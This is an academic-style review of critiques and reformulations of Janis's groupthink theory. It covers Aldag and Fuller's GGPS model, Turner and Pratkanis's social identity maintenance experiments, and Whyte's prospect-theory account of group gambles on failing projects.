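# Groupthink after Janis: the main critiques and reformulations

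## Janis's theory, and Aldag and Fuller's critique and alternative

Groupthink is a theory of how capable people make bad decisions as a group. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, introduced it in a 1971 article in *Psychology Today* and set it out at length in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He examined four episodes in American foreign and military policy (the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the crossing into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam) and compared them with two decisions he thought were well made, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1982 he added the Watergate cover-up. He defined groupthink as what happens in a cohesive in-group when "members' strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". He chose the word to echo Orwell's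 "doublethink".

Janis's theory is a causal chain that begins with antecedent conditions. The main one is cohesion, the forces that keep members in a group. Janis held that moderate to high cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient without other conditions. Some of these are faults in how the group is set up, such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, or the lack of a settled procedure for weighing options. Others are situational, such as an outside threat with little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, or low self-esteem after a recent failure. These conditions produce concurrence-seeking, the striving for agreement. Its eight symptoms include feelings of invulnerability, self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest of the group. The symptoms lead to seven defects in the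 decision process. For example, the group may survey few alternatives, never reconsider those it rejected, or make no contingency plan. These defects lower the chance of a good outcome.

In *Beyond Fiasco*, management researchers Aldag and Fuller (1993) reported that other authors had cited Janis's work more than 700 times between January 1989 and June 1992. They reviewed the evidence for his theory study by study and found much less of it than the theory's fame would suggest.

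### The laboratory record

The best-supported link is between directive leadership and narrower discussion. In 1977 Matie Flowers put undergraduates into teams, some made up of acquaintances and some of strangers, and gave them a personnel crisis at a school to resolve. She had trained some leaders in an open style and others in a closed style, in which they pressed for their own solution and a unanimous vote. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members knew each other made no difference, and Flowers suggested dropping cohesion from the theory as a critical variable. Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, which gave college students a hypothetical business problem, also found that groups with directive leaders proposed fewer alternatives. Contrary to Janis's theory, members of the less cohesive groups held back more information.

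Other experiments found only slightly more evidence that cohesion matters. In 1978, John Courtright asked teams of first-year students how the University of Iowa should recruit. He told half the teams that their members were compatible and the other half that their members would probably not like each other. Among teams told to cooperate and hurry, the supposedly compatible ones disagreed less. This was his only significant finding, but he still judged Janis's theory essentially correct. Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink*, manipulated cohesion and the adequacy of decision procedures, and found mixed support for the theory only after redefining the cohesion categories.

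In a 1986 study, Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari had teams of business students compete in a management simulation and then answer questionnaires. They used path analysis, which assumes a causal order among variables and uses their correlations to estimate how strongly each one raises or lowers the next. Several links ran opposite to Janis's predictions. Aldag and Fuller report that greater cohesion was associated with less self-censorship, more dissent and more alternatives. But *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review by Esser (1998), a psychologist who had run several groupthink experiments himself, reports the opposite result for dissent, with cohesive groups discouraging it more, as Janis would predict. The two reviews agree on self-censorship and alternatives, so those reversals are safe to cite, but the one on dissent is not.

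Nobody had tested the whole model. By Moorhead and Montanari's count, the fullest test before their own, Courtright's, had covered two of seven antecedents, three of seven defects and none of the symptoms. Every experiment used students working on simulated or hypothetical problems, often in groups that had existed for less than an afternoon. These limits leave the theory with little support. They also mean that finding no effect of cohesion among undergraduates who have just read that they will get along is weak evidence about a president and his closest advisers.

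### Starting from the fiasco

The case studies avoid that artificiality but have a worse problem. Janis wrote that he began studying fiascoes to find sources of error, and most of those who followed him also took a decision that had gone badly and searched it for symptoms. Even if every fiasco featured self-censorship and a domineering leader, we couldn't tell whether these caused the failures without knowing how often they occur in decisions that go well, and how often decisions fail without them. People who see only cases where the features and failure occur together tend to infer a connection anyway, an error psychologists call illusory correlation. Aldag and Fuller found it doubly ironic that a focus on fiascoes rules out learning even what causes fiascoes. Janis did include two successes, but that is very few, and he knew how all of his cases had ended when he sorted them.

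Knowing how a group's decision turned out changes what people report about how the group made it. Guzzo, Wagner and colleagues (1986) present experimental evidence for this in *Implicit theories and the evaluation of group process and performance*. People who heard that a group had performed poorly were more likely to report that its members had been, for example, unwilling to listen to one another. Most people have a rough theory of what bad groups are like, and they use it to fill the gaps in what they saw. People who write memoirs or testify about a failed invasion are in the same position, because they already know it failed.

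Even the leadership finding is less solid than it looks. A leader who promotes one answer and shuts off exploration of the others produces, almost by definition, an "incomplete survey of alternatives", which is one of the decision-making defects Janis listed, so it is unsurprising to find the two together. A link between directive leadership and *worse decisions* would not be true by definition, but the early experiments did not find one. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, list Flowers and Leana among the studies that found no harm to performance, though by Esser's account Flowers never assessed decision quality.

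James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer's 1989 quantitative case study of the space shuttle Challenger launch has all of these problems except the last. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Esser and Lindoerfer went through the presidential commission's report and extracted the 88 statements that concerned an antecedent, a symptom or a defect. They coded each as a positive instance of groupthink (evidence that the element was present) or a negative one. Positive instances outnumbered negative ones by two to one, and in the 24 hours before launch the ratio rose and stayed high.

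The ratio is hard to interpret without one from a launch that went well. Esser and Lindoerfer conceded that they had no comparison group and that their instances of defective decision-making might fit any theory of poor decisions. Aldag and Fuller added that the coding seemed to count as positive any statement that did not directly contradict groupthink, and that no statement in the report bore on cohesion, the one antecedent Janis called necessary. The ratio could have risen because groups converge as they near a decision, whether they decide well or badly. The evidence may also be skewed, because the commission's task was to find out what had gone wrong and its witnesses all knew that something had.

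### How much of the pattern has to be there

Part of the dispute is about what counts as groupthink. On the strong reading, the characteristics occur together, and the antecedents cause the symptoms, which cause the defects, which cause the bad outcome. On the weak reading, only some of the characteristics need to be present, and the causal order is only a suggestion. Aldag and Fuller observed that people tend to use the weak reading when the data have failed to fit the strong one.

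Most groups that solve problems together come to believe in their solution, and most feel some pressure to agree. If those two symptoms are enough to diagnose groupthink, as the weak reading allows, then nearly every committee that finished its business had it, including the ones that got it right. Mindguards and self-censorship distinguish groupthink better, so a defender of the weak reading would at least have to say which subset of symptoms is enough. Janis himself rejected this reading, writing in 1989 that an analyst must find practically all the symptoms, together with the antecedents and the defects.

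Esser replied that groupthink is better understood as a syndrome, which an observer can identify more confidently as more of its elements appear. Some symptoms will not apply in some settings. For example, a group without an opponent has nobody to stereotype, and a mindguard has nothing to keep out where no outside information exists. The amendment is reasonable, and medicine often uses syndromes, but calling something a syndrome requires evidence that its signs occur together more often than expected by chance. The questionnaire studies had mostly failed to find Janis's groupings. In Moorhead and Montanari's study, the items for the eight symptoms formed only four factors.

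### The general group problem-solving model

Aldag and Fuller also proposed an alternative, the general group problem-solving (GGPS) model. It takes Janis's variables, rewords them neutrally and adds what research on groups and on organisational politics suggested was missing. For example, "too few alternatives" becomes "number of alternatives", and "lack of leader impartiality" becomes "leader impartiality". The rewording matters because a questionnaire full of words like "symptom" and "defect" encourages negative answers, and because researchers cannot discover the benefits of a variable that can only take bad values.

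| Block | Kept from Janis in neutral wording | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedents | Cohesion, homogeneity, insulation, leader impartiality, procedural requirements, history of the group, prior goal attainment, stress from external threat | Task characteristics, stage of group development, group type, leader power, probability of future interaction, organisational political norms, members' political motives, prior discussion, goal definition |
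| Emergent group characteristics | All eight symptoms, divided into perceptions (such as vulnerability and unanimity) and processes (such as the treatment of dissenters) | None |
| Decision process | The seven defects | Explicit problem definition, quality of alternatives, source of the initial and of the final choice, emergence of a preferred alternative, decision rule, timing of convergence, gathering of information for later control |
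| Outcomes | Decision quality | Acceptance, adherence and implementation success; future motivation of leader and group, and future use of the group; satisfaction with leader, process and decision |

The antecedents also include the importance of the decision, its time pressure and its structure, which Janis had discussed but left out of his diagram. Aldag and Fuller dropped one of his antecedents, the moral dilemma of a group that sees no ethically acceptable option, because they found it too restrictive and too hard to assess.

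Several of the additions address puzzles in the laboratory findings. Aldag and Fuller added leader power because Flowers had noticed that Janis's leaders could reward and punish their subordinates, while hers had only a title. They added stage of development because Leana had argued that newly formed groups, whose members are unsure of their standing, may be more prone to the symptoms than mature groups, whose members feel secure enough to challenge each other. Task characteristics matter because some problems have an answer that everyone recognises as soon as one person finds it, which leaves the group little opportunity to talk itself into a mistake.

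The middle block adds no new variables, but its place in the model changes what the symptoms mean. Janis treated them as effects of pressure on a passive group. In the GGPS model, members may also produce them deliberately. A member may comply for political reasons, keeping quiet to gain favour or to stay on good terms with a coalition.

The decision process follows the usual stages of problem-solving, from identifying the problem to generating alternatives, evaluating them and choosing one. The important addition is timing, because a group needs divergent thinking to generate alternatives and convergence to choose among them. Convergence is therefore a problem only when it happens too early. The outcomes block covers more than decision quality, since people often use groups to get a decision that others will accept. It also includes effects that a rating of decision quality would miss, such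 as a leader resolving after one bruising meeting never to consult the group again.

A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches differ in practice. A seven-member committee in a university department has to save money, and the committee's head opens the meeting by proposing to close the language laboratory. Someone mentions one other option. Nobody objects to the closure, and after twenty minutes all seven members agree to it. An investigator using Janis's causal chain would look for a close-knit group and a leader who favoured one option, note that only one alternative was raised, suspect that members censored their own doubts, and expect a poor decision.

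Using the GGPS model, the same investigator would also ask whether the members had already discussed the matter. If they spent a month comparing five options in the corridor, the meeting only looks hasty because it ratified a choice they had already made. Another question is what power the head has over the members. If the head controls promotions, some of the silence may come from people who disagree but are protecting their careers. The decision rule matters too. Where a majority is enough, a member who knows she is outnumbered loses nothing by keeping quiet, but under a consensus rule she may keep quiet because her objection could hold up the whole decision. The investigator would also want to know whether the committee agreed before or after working out what the saving was for, and whether the people who teach in the laboratory will accept the closure. A second-best saving that the department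 accepts may serve it better than one that is best on paper but that the dean reverses in the spring.

But the model gives the investigator no basis for drawing conclusions from the answers. Aldag and Fuller acknowledged this, calling the GGPS model primarily descriptive. It assigns no weights to its variables, posits no fixed causal sequence and gives few guidelines about which paths through it are likely, and they doubted that anyone could test it as a whole. It is hard to see what result could count against it, which is awkward because Aldag and Fuller criticize groupthink researchers for seeking confirmation and remind them that science depends on disconfirmation. Janis had specified the direction of his links, so Moorhead and Montanari could find that some ran the opposite way. The GGPS model does suggest narrower, testable hypotheses, such as that perceived unanimity leads a group to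 adopt a consensus rule. As a theory, though, it is a checklist, and in 1993 Aldag and Fuller offered it as a complement to groupthink. They thought it premature to abandon Janis's model, which was still the most conspicuous source of practical advice for groups in a crisis.

### The quarrel after 1993

Five years later, in *Organizational Tonypandy*, Fuller and Aldag (1998) called the quarter-century of groupthink an "unfortunate episode" in research on group problem-solving and urged researchers to abandon the model's determinism. They used "Tonypandy" to mean a situation in which knowledgeable people fail to speak out against a popular but false belief. They wrote as self-declared devil's advocates, so some of their harshness is for effect. Much of their complaint was about the theory's reception, because researchers had ignored the published critiques and textbooks still presented groupthink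 as fact.

Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, an article for the magazine *The Psychologist*, held to that verdict and had stronger evidence for it. In 2000 Won-Woo Park had tested 23 of the model's predictions in one experiment with participants in assigned roles. Two results were significant in the predicted direction, seven were significant in the opposite direction, and fourteen were not significant. At the conventional 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so two successes are weak support and the seven reversals are unlikely to be due to chance, though tests within one experiment are not independent. Park concluded that Janis's predictions were "only partially correct", which Aldag found remarkably gentle. Aldag still allowed that Janis's advice may help a new group under severe stress. He also accepted the use of "groupthink" to mean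 only excessive concurrence-seeking, as long as people recognise that the idea is older than Janis and that examples of it do not vindicate his model.

Esser's defence rests on a surprisingly similar account of the facts. In the eleven laboratory studies he reviewed, he too found little support for the effect of cohesion, fairly consistent support for the effect of leadership, and some for the effect of poor decision procedures. But he thought it was too early to say whether the theory should be kept, changed or discarded, because experimenters had not yet agreed on how to produce cohesion or how to measure most of the symptoms. His point about cohesion was fair, since most experimenters had manipulated liking and few had made sure that members saw themselves as a group. A later experiment, *Testing the groupthink model*, also strengthened the leadership result somewhat. It measured the full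 range of symptoms, and groups whose leaders promoted a preferred solution showed more of them, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. After 25 years, though, it is harder to accept Esser's case for more time, and a false theory can also have the heuristic value he stressed.

Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations. Each team picked a crisis from the past year, and its members rated six of Janis's eight symptoms, the quality of the decision process, the team's activities and its success. The six symptoms did not form a reliable scale (their combined reliability was .25) and split into two factors, which Choi and Kim named concurrence seeking and group identity. Concurrence seeking comprised pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship. It was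 associated with defective decision-making, as Janis's theory predicts, but its correlation with performance was a non-significant −.19. Group identity comprised feelings of invulnerability, morality and unanimity, and correlated at .47 with better performance.

Aldag and Fuller had anticipated something like this when they argued, from research on individuals, that a flattering view of oneself can be most useful under threat. Choi and Kim offered a similar explanation, that such feelings raise morale and collective efficacy, the group's shared belief that it can do the job. The finding still calls for caution, because the group identity scale had a reliability of only .45 and Choi and Kim built it after seeing the data. The teams were also looking back, and a team that has come through a crisis will remember having been united and confident, so knowing the outcome again biases the evidence,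 this time in the group's favor. The item for the "illusion of invulnerability" asked whether members had been confident of producing high-quality solutions, and in a good team that confidence is justified. The study most damages the idea that the symptoms form one syndrome, including Esser's version of that idea. The strongest correlate of performance, at .56, was how actively a team dealt with people outside it, and much of that activity is part of carrying out a decision, a stage Janis's model barely covers.

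The papers by Fuller and Aldag and by Esser had appeared together in 1998, in a special issue of *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* for the theory's 25th anniversary. The editors, Turner and Pratkanis, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in those 25 years and remarked that their contributors had drawn contradictory conclusions from the same evidence. They sorted the responses into rejection, reformulation and revitalization. They placed Fuller and Aldag under rejection. Revitalization included Esser, Paul 't Hart on ways of preventing groupthink, and Moorhead and two colleagues on its dangers in organisations built around teams. Reformulation was the largest group. It included Glen Whyte on collective efficacy, Roderick Kramer on the motive to keep political power, Clark McCauley on conformity pressures, and Randall Peterson and colleagues on a method for analysing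 historical decisions. It also included the editors' own paper, which proposed defining cohesion as a shared identity that members try to protect.

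## Protecting the group's image: Turner and Pratkanis

Marlene Turner, a management researcher at San Jose State University, and Anthony Pratkanis, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, suspected that cohesion had little effect in earlier experiments because experimenters had tested the wrong kind, mutual liking. They kept Janis's idea that a close group under threat decides badly, but thought later researchers had neglected the members' desire to protect a favourable image of the group. In their social identity maintenance (SIM) model, groupthink is the members' joint effort to protect that image.

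The process begins when members categorise themselves as a group and see one another as fellow members more than as separate people. Social identity theory, on which the model is based, holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. Members therefore form a flattering view of the group and have a personal reason to defend it. When a shared threat, such as the prospect of failing in public, endangers this image, they try to protect it, and many of Janis's symptoms are ways of doing so. Rationalising the plan, feeling invulnerable and disparaging outsiders all help members keep thinking well of the group, while self-censorship and pressure on dissenters suppress criticism that could change their view. The decision suffers because members avoid scrutinising the plan, since any flaws they found might reflect badly on the group.

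Suppose a student journalist has just written that the university committee that wants to close the language laboratory is incompetent. If the members see themselves as seven lecturers who attend the same meeting, the article is a nuisance and may even make them more careful. But if they identify with the committee as a group, they will see anyone who now calls the closure a mistake as siding with the journalist.

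Turner and Pratkanis (1998) presented the mature form of their model in *A Social Identity Maintenance Model of Groupthink*. According to Haslam's summary in *Psychology in Organizations* (2004), the model emphasises threats from rival groups. It also predicts that pressure will be strongest on members who identify closely with the group, feel locked into it and would suffer personally if things went wrong.

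### Cohesion without liking

The case for redefining cohesion goes back to Bertram Raven's 1974 study of the Nixon White House. Raven found little team spirit and a good deal of personal antagonism among the president's aides, yet all of them wanted "with all their hearts and souls to be in that group". Janis counted the Watergate cover-up as groupthink, and cohesion was the only antecedent he called necessary. The cover-up meets that condition if cohesion rests on a shared identity that members badly want to keep, but not if it means mutual liking.

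The same change would explain the earlier null results, since friends in a laboratory may never think of themselves as a group. But because the variable was redefined after it failed its tests, the new version must also predict something the old one did not.

### A production line and a video camera

Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) reported three experiments in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*. In Experiment 1, 180 undergraduates worked in groups of three on the Parasol Subassembly case, a management exercise by Norman Maier. In the case, a team that assembles car instrument panels has fallen behind, largely because work piles up in front of Joe, an ageing worker with limited abilities. Two coders scored each group's solution on Maier's scale from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers scores 1, because the case rules it out. Removing Joe from his station scores 3, promoting him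 scores 4, and rotating the workers every hour so that nothing piles up scores 7. Groups that do not explore further tend to settle on removing Joe. Turner and colleagues treated this tempting but mediocre answer as equivalent to the plan favoured by a directive leader in Janis's theory.

To create a shared identity, the experimenters gave half the groups a name, such as Barracuda, to wear on their name tags, and had members spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups got no name and listed their differences. To create a threat, they set up a video camera and told half the groups that recordings of badly functioning groups would be shown in university and corporate training courses. The rest heard only that they were piloting a new case.

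| Condition in Experiment 1 | Mean solution quality (1–7) | Mean threat reported afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity and threat | 2.39 | 2.47 |
| Threat alone | 3.87 | 1.99 |
| Shared identity alone | 3.4 | 2.01 |
| Neither | 2.32 | 2.38 |

Groups with both a shared identity and a threat did worse on average than they would have by removing Joe. No earlier experiment had produced poor decisions by combining Janis's antecedents. But the most important comparison for SIM, between named groups with and without the threat, did not reach significance. The significant differences were between groups under threat alone and each of the two low-scoring conditions.

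### What the pattern means for Janis

Janis never specified how his antecedents of groupthink combine, and Turner and colleagues distinguished three interpretations. On the strict interpretation, groupthink occurs only when all the antecedents are present. On the additive interpretation, each additional antecedent makes decisions worse. On the liberal interpretation, the result depends on which antecedents combine, so two together may do harm that neither does alone.

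Groups with neither antecedent should have made good decisions under the strict interpretation and the best decisions under the additive one. Instead, they had the lowest mean of the four, so the data fit only the liberal interpretation. In their introduction to the 1998 anniversary issue, Turner and Pratkanis wrote that no published study supported the strict or the additive interpretation. The liberal interpretation's fit is weak evidence for it, because almost any pattern would be compatible with it. Turner and colleagues did give it some content before presenting their results, using earlier research to argue that a shared identity or a threat would each improve decisions on its own and that groups with neither would lack this benefit.

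The groups with neither antecedent are still a problem for SIM. They had been given no image to protect and no threat to it, yet they did as badly as the groups that supposedly had groupthink. Turner and colleagues cited Janis's suggestion that members of such groups bargain as rivals, but didn't develop the explanation. Haslam argues that the two kinds of failure differ, because the groups with neither antecedent were less confident in their poor solutions. But the difference in confidence was marginal, and named groups were more confident than unnamed ones whether or not they were under threat. Poor decisions can have several causes, as Turner and colleagues accepted, so a low score alone doesn't show that members were protecting their group's image.

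### Did the manipulations work?

The questionnaires raised a more basic doubt, because members of named groups did not rate their groups as more cohesive than members of unnamed groups did. Members reported the most threat in the two conditions with the worst solutions, although one of these conditions involved no threat and not all of the differences were significant. A simpler explanation would be that anxious groups decided badly. Alternatively, since members answered the questions after the task, they may have become anxious because they could tell it had gone badly.

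Experiment 2 addressed the doubt about cohesion. Seventy-two students, again in threes, went through only the naming and listing exercise and then completed two established cohesion scales. Named groups scored higher on both (17.6 against 15.2 out of 21, and 29.1 against 26.5 out of 36), while the index from Experiment 1 again showed no difference. The exercise therefore had some effect, but most of the items on those scales cover how well members got along, how much they liked one another and whether they would want to work together again. This is close to the mutual liking that SIM was meant to replace, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the students had come to see themselves as a group.

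### An excuse for failure

Experiment 3 tested the proposed motive by giving some groups an excuse. It drew on research into self-handicapping, the tendency of people who doubt their ability to set up or claim an obstacle they can blame if they fail. In 1981 M. L. Snyder and colleagues gave people either solvable or unsolvable anagrams that supposedly measured intelligence, followed by a new set. Those who had faced the unsolvable ones did worse on the new set, unless they heard music that the experimenters had described as distracting. The music apparently gave them an excuse, so they didn't need to create one by performing badly. If threatened groups decide badly for a similar reason, an excuse should improve their decisions.

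This time 123 students formed 41 groups of three, and every group got a name and listed what its members had in common. Some groups worked without a threat and others under the threat of the training video. A third set faced the same threat while synthesizer music played, and the experimenter told them the music would probably harm their performance. A sign in view of the camera announced the music, because an excuse works only if the people judging know about it. In a pretest with 40 groups, the music had not affected performance.

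Threatened groups averaged 2.17 without the excuse and 3.68 with it, almost the same as the 3.66 of groups under no threat. The difference between the threatened groups without the excuse and the other two conditions combined was significant at the 5 per cent level.

This is the best evidence for SIM, and it counters the objection about anxiety. Groups with the excuse reported slightly more threat than those without it (15.4 versus 14.7 on a new index, where unthreatened groups scored 11.2), but they made much better decisions. The new index also confirmed that the groups had felt threatened, which the measure in Experiment 1 had failed to show.

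It is less clear that the members were protecting the *group's* image. The anagram effect occurred in people working alone, so each student may have been protecting only their own image. The experimenters tried to rule this out by promising to black out everyone's face in the recordings. Experiment 1 also provides evidence against this explanation, because unnamed groups under threat had the highest mean, which individual self-protection would not predict. Experiment 3 did not test the explanation directly, because it had no condition that gave the excuse to threatened groups without a shared identity.

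The experiments also do not show what went wrong in the discussions. Members did not report the strongest symptoms in the conditions where decisions were expected to show groupthink. In Experiment 1, members of named groups felt more comfortable raising disagreements than members of unnamed groups, the opposite of self-censorship, and threatened members were if anything less annoyed by dissent. In Experiment 3, none of the measured groupthink symptoms differed between conditions. The threatened groups also did not rush to agree, taking about 26 minutes compared with 20 for groups under no threat.

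Turner and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that people protecting their group's image will not admit to faults in its discussions and may not notice them. Janis had described a similar effect among President Johnson's advisers on Vietnam, whose tolerance of harmless dissent let them believe they welcomed criticism. Their argument is plausible, but it means that questionnaires can neither confirm nor refute the model. To test it, researchers would have to code what members said during the discussions.

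As in the earlier experiments, the participants were students in short-lived groups. But because they shared an identity only briefly and risked only mild embarrassment, the results seem more likely to understate the effect than to exaggerate it.

### Tests by other researchers

In 1998, Michael Hogg and Sarah Hains ran the most direct independent test of the new definition of cohesion. According to Haslam, they formed groups at random, from friends, or around a shared identity. Members of the last kind imagined they were a student union executive and chose a name to reflect their policies. Each group then decided whether to close a cinema that showed non-commercial films, and its members had different information about the cinema's prospects. Identification with the group generally predicted two symptoms of groupthink, the desire for consensus and verbal pressure to conform, better than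 friendship did. Hogg and Hains concluded that groups should weaken shared identification if they want to avoid groupthink, and that friendships may even protect against it.

Other researchers studied whether people with a shared identity stick with a failing project. Beth Dietz-Uhler (1996) had students play town councillors building a playground. The news grew worse over three rounds, from a budget overrun to an injured child and threatened lawsuits. The more strongly members identified with the council, the more money they were willing to commit in the last round and the more arguments they made for continuing. High identifiers also became more emotional as the project faltered, but emotion was associated with more cautious spending, so panic doesn't explain their persistence. Haslam, Jetten, Webley and colleagues (2006), in *Sticking to our guns*, found the same tendency in two experiments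 that manipulated identity. Participants with a shared identity stayed committed to a troubled project through all three phases, while those led to think of themselves as individuals lost faith and reduced its funding.

These studies support the role of identity better than the claim that it damages decisions. Persistence is sometimes right, and Haslam objects that researchers make a value judgement when they call such choices faulty. For example, whether a council is foolish or brave to finish an expensive playground may depend on how much one values playgrounds. The objection is weaker in the Parasol case, where a group could score 1 by hiring workers who did not exist. Haslam counts "propping up ailing workers" as the mistake in that case, but on Maier's scale the best solution keeps Joe on the line, and removing him is mediocre.

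The evidence on threat is more mixed. Thompson, Kray and colleagues (1998) compared groups of friends with groups of nonfriends, and had relevant authorities treat only some of them with respect. Cohesive groups that received little respect were the most likely to keep investing in a losing course of action. Disrespect from an authority plausibly threatens a group's image, so the result fits SIM, but the cohesive groups were groups of friends, which suggests that liking still matters. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* describes a simulated conflict among 31 groups of male college students. Large increases in perceived threat were associated with worse problem-solving whether cohesion was rising or stable. That fits poorly with Experiment 1, where threat alone did no harm, although the groups with stable cohesion may already have been highly cohesive.

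Choi and Kim's survey of company teams is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the model. Although the teams faced a crisis, those with more of the group identity symptoms reported fewer defects in their decisions and better performance. A defender of SIM could reply that these symptoms only roughly measure shared identity, and that not every crisis threatens a team's image. Losing a supplier, for example, need not make anyone think less of the team.

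### Why the usual remedies might backfire

In practice, SIM matters most for Janis's advice. He recommended that groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, consult outside experts, split into subgroups and hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts. Turner and colleagues warned that all of these could make matters worse when members are protecting the group's image. A second-chance meeting gives them another opportunity to reassure one another. Competing subgroups, experts and devil's advocates may help if they reduce the threat to the image, but they may also add to it. Haslam explains the danger in terms of group membership, arguing that people who see the devil's advocate as an agent of the other side will close ranks against the criticism. If the university committee brought in an accountant to check its savings, its response would depend largely on whether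 members saw the accountant as a colleague or as the journalist's ally.

The warnings follow from the model, but Turner and colleagues did not test them in 1992, since none of their experiments included a devil's advocate or an outside expert. Turner and Pratkanis (1994), in *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink*, instead recommended reducing the pressure to protect the group's identity and stimulating intellectual conflict. The excuse in Experiment 3 served the first aim by separating the group's reputation from the result. Its use outside a laboratory is doubtful, because people who have to live with a decision may not want those who made it to have an excuse ready. The two aims can also conflict, because members who fear for the group's image may take an argument about the plan as an attack on the group.

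Turner and Pratkanis (2014), in *Preventing Groupthink Risk through Deliberative Discussion*, tested strategies for deliberative discussion as a remedy for groupthink. They gave groups of three a complex decision task and a manipulation designed to create a shared identity. Half the groups faced a collective threat, and some groups in each half received the strategies. Threatened groups made the worst decisions in the experiment when they lacked the strategies and the best when they had them, better even than unthreatened groups that used the strategies.

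So threat must do more than muddle thinking. It may also give members a reason to work hard, which would explain why unnamed groups under threat had the highest mean in 1992. But SIM isn't needed to explain the result. A good procedure may help most when people are motivated to use it, and Janis had already listed the lack of such a procedure as an antecedent of groupthink. To tell these explanations apart, the experiment would have needed groups without a shared identity.

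## Losses and overconfidence: Whyte's two accounts

Glen Whyte, a management researcher at the University of Toronto, thought that a group could make the kind of mistake Janis described without having an image to protect. In *Groupthink Reconsidered*, a 1989 article, he traced the mistake to how members see their choice. His account, prospect polarization, has three steps and doesn't require the members to be close. Members compare their options with a reference point, such as what they had before things went wrong, and by that standard every option looks like a loss. Most of them then prefer a gamble that might avoid the loss to a smaller, certain loss. Finally, discussion and pressure for uniformity strengthen the majority's preference until the whole group backs the gamble.

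### Why losses invite gambles

The preference for gambling comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losing 200 therefore feels less than twice as bad as losing 100. In 1992 they estimated the subjective value of gaining an amount *x* as *x* to the power 0.88, and of losing it as −2.25 times *x* to the power 0.88. The exponent makes each further loss matter less, while the 2.25 represents loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

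Suppose a company board of five has put money into a product that is failing. Dropping it means a sure loss of 100. Carrying on gives an even chance of losing 210 or losing nothing, so the expected loss is 105 and dropping the product is slightly better. But the sure loss has a subjective value of about −130, while the gamble's is half of −249, or about −124. A typical member would therefore carry on. Loss aversion does not affect this choice, because its coefficient of 2.25 multiplies the value of both options. The calculation also leaves out probability weighting, the tendency to treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, people weight an even chance of a loss at slightly less than one half, which would make the gamble more attractive still.

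If the members have already written off the whole 210, then from that reference point dropping the product is a sure gain of 110, and carrying on is an even chance of gaining 210 or nothing. The values are about 63 and 55, so the same member would now drop the product, although the sums of money have not changed.

An analyst who can choose the reference point can therefore explain either decision. Kahneman and Tversky took the reference point to be the status quo in most cases, but allowed that people may instead compare outcomes with what they expected or hoped for. A researcher can try to set it in an experiment through the wording of the problem, but an analyst of a historical case has to infer it, usually knowing how the decision turned out. For the managers who decided to launch Challenger, another postponement was a sure loss compared with the planned schedule. Compared with having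 an intact shuttle on the pad, it was a much smaller loss, and launching put the shuttle at risk. To test the account on such a case, an analyst would need evidence from before the decision that showed which comparison the managers were making.

### What a majority does to a preference

Suppose each of the five board members independently favours the gamble with probability 0.7. If they vote, the gamble wins with probability 0.84, even though nobody has pressured anyone or changed anyone's mind. Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, analysed this effect with a model that gives the probability of each group decision for every possible initial split of opinion. A majority rule enlarges an option's lead among individuals, and the effect grows with the size of the group. With eleven members, the gamble would win with probability 0.92. Kerr and colleagues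 compare this to the American presidential election of 1992, when Bill Clinton's lead of 6 percentage points among voters became a lead of 37 points in the electoral college.

The result depends on how the group combines its members' preferences. The table shows the board of five under three of the rules that Kerr and colleagues considered.

| How the group decides | Chance the group gambles if each member favours it with probability 0.7 | Same, with probability 0.4 |
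|---|---|---|
| The majority wins | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Each option's chance equals its share of supporters | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Every option with at least one supporter has an equal chance | 0.58 | 0.47 |

According to Kerr and colleagues, majority rules have the widest support in experiments, especially for questions with no demonstrably correct answer. But a majority rule makes the group *less* likely to gamble when most members lean towards caution. Whyte's account therefore predicts that groups will gamble more than individuals only if seeing the options as losses has already led more than half the members to favour the gamble. Discussion can work in the same way. Rice's (2010) thesis on why people persist with failing projects, *Escalation of commitment behaviour*, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro's point that discussion may lead a group to quit if its members already lean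 that way.

Whyte relied on group polarization, the tendency of discussion to strengthen the view that was dominant at the start. But voting alone can make a group's decisions more extreme than its members' preferences, so a higher rate of gambling does not show that discussion changed anyone's mind or that members felt pressure to agree. Such pressure would explain why outvoted members stop objecting, which voting alone does not.

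### Groups and losing projects

Whyte tested his ideas on escalating commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action. The usual explanation, developed by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, was self-justification, in which people keep investing to show that their original decision was right. Whyte thought that people who have already spent money see quitting as a sure loss and carrying on as a chance to avoid it. In 1993 he gave six investment scenarios to individuals and to groups. Sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered, influenced the groups' choices more than the individuals'. He concluded that escalation could occur without a need for self-justification. Three years later, Kerr and colleagues could find no other study comparing individuals and groups on sunk costs.

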